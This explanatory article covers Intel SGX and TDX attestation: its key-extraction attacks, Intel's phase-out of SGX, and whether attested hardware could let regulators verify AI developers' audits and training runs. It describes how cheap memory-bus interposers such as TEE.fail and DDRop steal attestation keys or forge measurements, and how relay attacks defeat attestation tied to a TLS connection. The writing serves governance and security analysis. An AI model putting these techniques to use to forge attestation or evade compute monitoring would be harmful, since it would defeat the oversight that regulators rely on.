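Intel holds that patches and TCB recovery restore trust, but its *Platform Security Guidance* makes this conditional on all relevant parties installing the updates. In its reply to SGAxe, which The Hacker News printed, Intel stressed that microcode had already dealt with the underlying flaw.

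Once the recovery is complete, a patched machine has new attestation keys and verifiers can reject the old ones, which gives future sessions good protection. It does not protect data that attackers have already taken, such as the Secret Network's past transactions. An up-to-date status also does not prove that a machine is safe, since the SGAxe machine had one when the researchers extracted its keys.

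Recovery is harder still when the stolen key is built into the chip. In August 2024, Mark Ermolov of the security company Positive Technologies extracted two root keys, one for attestation and one for sealing, from Gemini Lake, a family of low-cost Intel processors. The keys were encrypted, and Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw* concluded that attackers couldn't use them. But on 31 March 2026, a researcher from Positive Technologies announced the extraction of the Global Wrapping Key, which decrypts the SGX key of an individual device.

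Intel (2026) responded a week later that the problem affects only Gemini Lake and its refreshed version, not TDX. It added that the researcher had physical access to machines that lacked current patches and whose manufacturers had not switched on the recommended write protection. The work built on flaws dating back to 2017. Intel advised manufacturers to configure their machines properly and said it would update its attestation service to refer to a security advisory for these chips.

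This is reassuring for data centres, since nobody rents out servers with Gemini Lake processors, but less so for a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel chip. An attacker can buy the weakest model the verifier still accepts, which gives them physical access to it, and leave it unpatched. The practical remedy is to stop accepting those chips, because no update can change a secret fixed in the hardware at the factory.

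### The withdrawal

Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors first, starting with Core chips released in 2021. Intel said it was moving to "purpose-built security technologies" for PCs, and that its Xeon server platforms were "full steam ahead" with SGX.

PowerDVD needed SGX to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, so it could not play them on PCs with the newer chips, which lack SGX. People who bought one of these PCs had to keep an older computer or buy a separate player, even to watch discs they already owned. The copy protection therefore depended on a shrinking stock of older processors, including the kind from which researchers had extracted keys.

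For servers, Intel said in a support article that there were "currently no plans to deprecate" SGX on the Xeon Scalable chips that had it. Intel last reviewed that article on 25 January 2022.

Intel next moved to close its older attestation service, EPID. It restricted access to the development version in September 2024 and set 2 April 2025 as the closing date for the whole service. It offered customers two replacements, an Intel attestation service called Tiber Trust Authority and the ECDSA scheme. According to Intel's *Services to Meet Today’s Heightened Security Demands*, the certificates for ECDSA are offered on selected Xeon processors, which was little help to developers whose software ran on customers' own PCs. The change had one security benefit, since ECDSA's per-platform certificates let a verifier notice if quotes from one machine start appearing in many places.

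In June 2026, Intel's *Computex 2026 Data Center Group Press Deck* (2026) still advertised "market leading" SGX and TDX on the new Xeon 6+. On 9 October, Intel announced that it would phase out SGX. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, the coming Diamond Rapids generation will be the last with SGX, and Intel will support existing platforms into the early 2030s. Roach (2026), in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*, reported that a server was running on Diamond Rapids at a trade show in November and that the launch was due in 2027.

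### Did the attacks cause it?

*Конец эпохи SGX* (Antipov, 2026) describes the spread of TDX among cloud companies as one of Intel's main arguments for withdrawing SGX. Microsoft, Google, IBM and Alibaba all offer TDX. Intel also plans to extend it to attached devices such as AI accelerators, and is working with Nvidia to coordinate the protection of processors and GPUs.

Intel's earlier statements support this explanation. In *From Data Protection to Competitive Edge*, Intel executive Echevarria recalls that early SGX took "a fair amount of skill" to integrate. Intel has also said that customers appreciate how easy TDX is to deploy. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets the decision as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies by protecting whole virtual machines from the start.

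Convenience explains Intel's choice to replace SGX with TDX much better than security does, and the attacks were probably a contributing cause at most. They made SGX harder to maintain, since each serious flaw required new microcode, new keys and months of coordination with manufacturers, and they may also have put developers off. But if security had been the main reason, TDX would be a strange replacement. It uses the same memory encryption as SGX on recent chips, requires customers to trust far more code, and is open to the memory-bus attacks that Intel acknowledged in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025).

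Antipov notes that customers who chose SGX because it let them verify one small program will have to redesign their systems. Intel also has to change how TDX attestation works. On current servers, an SGX quoting enclave produces the quotes for TDX virtual machines, so Intel needs somewhere else to keep the attestation key that signs them before it ships the first Xeon without SGX.

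## Can attested hardware verify AI rules when the suspect owns the machine?

In the examples so far, a hospital wanted proof from a cloud company it had chosen and could leave. Some proposals for AI governance would have a regulator or treaty partner use similar hardware to check an AI developer, which might own the machines that produce the proof. CyberLink had the same problem with PowerDVD, because its customers owned the PCs that were supposed to keep disc keys from them.

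### What a quote could prove

A regulator might want to know which model passed a safety test, which code and data produced a model, and how much computing went into training it. A quote identifies the code that one machine loaded. That code can also hash the files it reads and the results it writes, then include those hashes in the quote.

| Claim | What a genuine quote can establish | What it leaves open |
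|---|---|---|
| A model got a certain score on a safety test | The model, the test and the score | Whether the test was a good one |
| Certain code and data produced a model | The code, the data and the resulting weights | Any later training elsewhere |
| Training stayed under a computing limit | The work done on the machines that attest | The work done on all other machines |

A computing limit is the hardest of these to verify, because it concerns every machine the developer can use. A thousand genuine quotes don't show that the developer used no other machine, so the regulator also needs a reliable count of the developer's chips.

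Forough and colleagues note that protecting an AI agent's model does not automatically protect the databases and tools the agent uses. They also list alignment with the EU's AI Act among the open problems for confidential computing.

### Running a safety test in a protected machine

A test score is the easiest claim to attest. The developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the questions, since the developer could train on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that keeps both secret:

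1. After remote attestation, the developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test to a TEE that runs published code.
2. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so neither party's code can interfere with the rest of the system.
3. The TEE publishes the score in a public log, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test.
4. When the developer later offers the model to users, another TEE checks that its hash matches the log and attests to each answer.

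The last step lets users check that they are getting the model that the auditor tested.

The prototype runs without a GPU on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves rather than SGX. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, so 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours.

Those 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the $2.61 cost on an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect an overhead of about five times with a protected GPU. The prototype's price is affordable for an occasional audit but far too high for serving users.

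The model also had to be compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit in memory. The compressed copy scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full version. A regulator testing the compressed copy for dangerous abilities might therefore miss something the original can do. The system can attest that one model is a compressed version of the other, but not that they behave alike.

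Schnabl and colleagues include physical attackers in their threat model and rely on memory encryption to stop them. In the prototype, Amazon owned the servers, so the developer would have had no physical access. If the developer ran the same design on its own TDX servers, memory encryption would be the only defense against physical attack. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that a verifier can choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one of those systems could expose the model and the test.

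### Monitoring training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a three-part scheme for checking whether developers follow rules on large training runs. The scheme assumes that a developer would break a rule only if it could still appear to comply.

Firmware on each AI chip pauses work at random moments, saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory, and records their hash. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, settings and intermediate weights, and must show that the training it describes produced the recorded weights. Governments track chips through the supply chain so that inspectors know which ones each developer owns and can examine a random sample.

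Inspectors can check a fairly small sample of chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and uses 314 of them for a year on a forbidden run of about 10^25 operations. If each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, the chance that a given chip saves them at least once in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%. A randomly chosen chip has a chance of about q = 0.00314 × 0.95 = 0.003 of holding evidence. The chance that n inspections all find no evidence is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 10% at about 771 inspections over the year. For a run 13 times larger, 60 inspections are enough to reach the same 10%.

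Shavit also estimated how many inspections it would take to find a run of 10^25 operations anywhere among 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. The estimate was 232,000 inspections a year, which would require about 232 inspectors if each could check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the number of chips.

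The scheme has gaps that better attestation wouldn't close. By 2023, chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. AI chips also run other work, such as climate models, that Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips the owner let inspectors monitor.

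Ideally, each chip would report its records remotely, with an attestation that its firmware was genuine. Shavit did not think this would stop a well-resourced developer, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation. Inspectors therefore have to check the chips for signs of tampering as well as read the records.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose adding a "guarantee processor" that monitors the AI chip and a secure enclosure that protects the hardware from tampering. The report, commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, also covers uses in treaties, which would require other countries to trust these devices. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) discuss building the system into new chips, retrofitting existing ones,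 and changing only firmware or software. Unlike SGX, the full design treats physical protection as part of the system.

### Cheap attacks on the memory bus

A memory interposer is a circuit that sits between a processor and a memory module and records or alters the traffic. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung et al., 2020) showed that an attacker could follow an enclave's memory accesses by reading the unencrypted addresses on the bus. Estimates from that period put the equipment at about $170,000, which made such attacks seem unlikely. Researchers have since built four much more damaging attacks, some for a tiny fraction of that price.

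| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Result on SGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Records traffic | Extracted attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Decrypted an enclave's data |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Records traffic | Extracted attestation keys and an application's private key |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Discards writes | Affects SGX on servers, but the forged attestation was on TDX |

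WireTap's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the stolen keys let an attacker pose as genuine SGX hardware, as the keys stolen with SGAxe had. Battering RAM's interposer cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the university where part of the team works. An attacker could switch it on after the machine had started and the firmware had finished checking for overlapping memory addresses. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that the attackers copied ciphertext from a trusted enclave into one they controlled, which let them read the original data.

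On 22 October 2025, Keysight wrote that these weaknesses did not directly apply to DDR5 or TDX. Six days later, Intel acknowledged TEE.fail, an attack that worked on DDR5 servers, including those with Intel's Xeon 6 processors.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe building their interposer for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. For each signature, the enclave picks a new secret number and uses it, a few bits at a time, to choose entries from a table. Because server chips encrypt memory deterministically, an observer who has recorded the table's ciphertexts can recognise which entries the enclave reads later. Those entries reveal the secret number, which the attackers combined with a single signature to calculate the signing key.

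The attackers took the PCK, the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys, from a machine with the status UpToDate. SGX and TDX both depend on this key, so the attackers could then sign false quotes for either technology on any computer.

TEE.fail also affected Nvidia's protected GPUs. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that GPU attestation relies on a protected virtual machine as its starting point. With forged TDX quotes, Chuang and colleagues could pass off another computer's GPU attestation as their own while running the actual work unprotected. Shavit had suggested that AI chips without attestation hardware could be permanently paired with a host processor that has it. TEE.fail shows that the host's memory would then need as much protection as the AI chip.

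They also attacked BuilderNet, which handles transactions worth millions of dollars a month on the Ethereum blockchain. BuilderNet uses TDX so that its users don't have to trust the people who run its machines. A dishonest operator could extract the system's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. AI governance faces a similar problem, because the person with physical access to the machine also has a reason to cheat.

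### DDRop and forged measurements

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) went beyond recording DDR5 traffic. Their interposer makes a memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. Because server chips don't guarantee freshness, the processor then treats the old data as new. The researchers priced the parts at $159 per device for a batch of ten, excluding development and assembly.

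TDX relies on trusted firmware to erase a new page table before use. An attacker who discards the writes that erase it can leave a false table in place, which gives a virtual machine they control access to memory it should not reach. The researchers used this to replace the virtual machine's measurement with that of a legitimate program, and TDX signed the false measurement as genuine. Gueron had warned in 2016 that without freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the latest data written, forged code could run under a genuine measurement.

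This is worse for a regulator than a leak, because the quote comes from real, up-to-date Intel hardware and is signed with that hardware's own key, but it identifies the wrong program. A second demonstration switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copied its data, but this worked only in TDX's default memory mode.

The attacker must also control the server's software, as The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) points out. This would hinder an intruder in a data centre, but a developer that owns its servers already has that control.

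### A genuine quote from the wrong machine

Some attacks need no physical access. Many systems attest while setting up a TLS connection, the encrypted kind that websites use. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, analyses seven ways to tie the attestation to the connection. None of them prevents a relay attack, in which the client accepts attestation evidence from one machine while connecting to another. The analysis includes an attacker who has obtained a temporary connection key from the genuine machine.

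SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp among the affected products. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered it vulnerable. They recommend attesting after the connection is in place and tying the evidence to a secret shared only by the two ends of the connection. One company, Privasys, switched to attesting after connecting that month.

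This flaw is in the protocols, so developers can fix it in software. It still matters for governance, because a regulator could have a genuine quote from an approved machine while communicating with a different one. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation should be only "one input into governance" of AI agents.

### Why a regulator can't accept Intel's exclusion

Intel considers memory-bus attacks out of scope and said TEE.fail did not change that position. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* quotes the company as saying that its server memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says such attacks are also out of scope for AMD's processors and that the company plans no mitigations.

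This position is reasonable for many cloud customers. A hospital can choose a large cloud company that guards its buildings, checks its staff and would lose business if it were caught spying. The remaining threats include rogue employees, police and people who tamper with memory modules during shipping. The Battering RAM researchers mentioned all three, according to SecurityWeek.

In AI governance, the developer under investigation may control the building, the staff and the deliveries. A regulator that assumes nobody with physical access will attack the machine is therefore assuming that the developer is honest, which is what it wants to check. The price of the attack equipment, $159 or even $1,000, would not deter a company that trains large models.

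The exclusion also affects the warnings a verifier receives. According to Sardar and colleagues, neither WireTap nor TEE.fail has an entry in CVE, the public register of security flaws. A machine exposed to these attacks can still have an UpToDate status, so a regulator relying on Intel's status reports would have no reason to reject it.

### Possible remedies

Tamper-evident enclosures are the most direct answer, but they have to cover the memory and wiring as well as the processor. Shavit expected inspectors to notice tampering because most hardware attacks physically damage the chip. An interposer can leave the chip intact because it fits between the processor and the memory module. Sealing all these parts is easier for AI accelerators, whose high-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the processor, than for host servers with removable modules. Technicians have to replace faulty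 modules, so each repair would need a new seal and probably a witness.

Inspectors also have to check the seals to see whether anyone has opened a server since the last inspection, because DDRop needs only one brief visit to install and then runs in software. With good seals, Shavit's random sampling could keep the work manageable. But the sampling figures assume that an inspector who picks the right chip will recognise either the evidence or the tampering.

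Stolen keys need a separate remedy because they work on any computer. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors from a list of machines in known, secure locations. Several blockchain projects are already adopting such checks. A regulator could likewise reject any quote signed with an unlisted machine's key. But if the developer runs the building, listing its machines doesn't make them secure. This remedy works best in data centres run by a neutral company or by both parties to a treaty.

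Better memory encryption would fix the weakness behind all four recent attacks. If the ciphertext changed with every write, an observer couldn't match repeated values as in WireTap and TEE.fail. Freshness checks would catch the old data that Battering RAM and DDRop put back. SGX's client chips had both protections, but Intel dropped them on servers to allow much larger enclaves. TechRadar reports that a fix probably requires new hardware and that such protections are hard to scale to large memories. Chuang and colleagues say Intel has indicated that microcode can't change the encryption on current processors.

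TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode is only a partial substitute. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, it would block tampering between virtual machines with different keys, but an attacker could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine. Even full freshness wouldn't hide the memory addresses that Lee and colleagues observed, or protect secrets that someone extracts from the chip itself, as happened with Gemini Lake.

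Training transcripts offer evidence that depends less on the hardware. A set of saved weights is one of more than 2^1,000,000 possibilities, so it would probably be very hard to invent a false transcript that leads to exactly those weights. Checking a transcript is also hard, because repeating a whole run takes as much computation as the original, small differences between machines prevent an exact match, and developers don't want to reveal their data. Shavit treated designing a practical check as an open research problem. The method also relies on the chip's firmware to save the right weights.

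Supply-chain records don't depend on anything a chip reports. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments can record where new ones go and check that they are still there. These records can show the most computing a developer could do with known chips, but not which models the developer trained with them.
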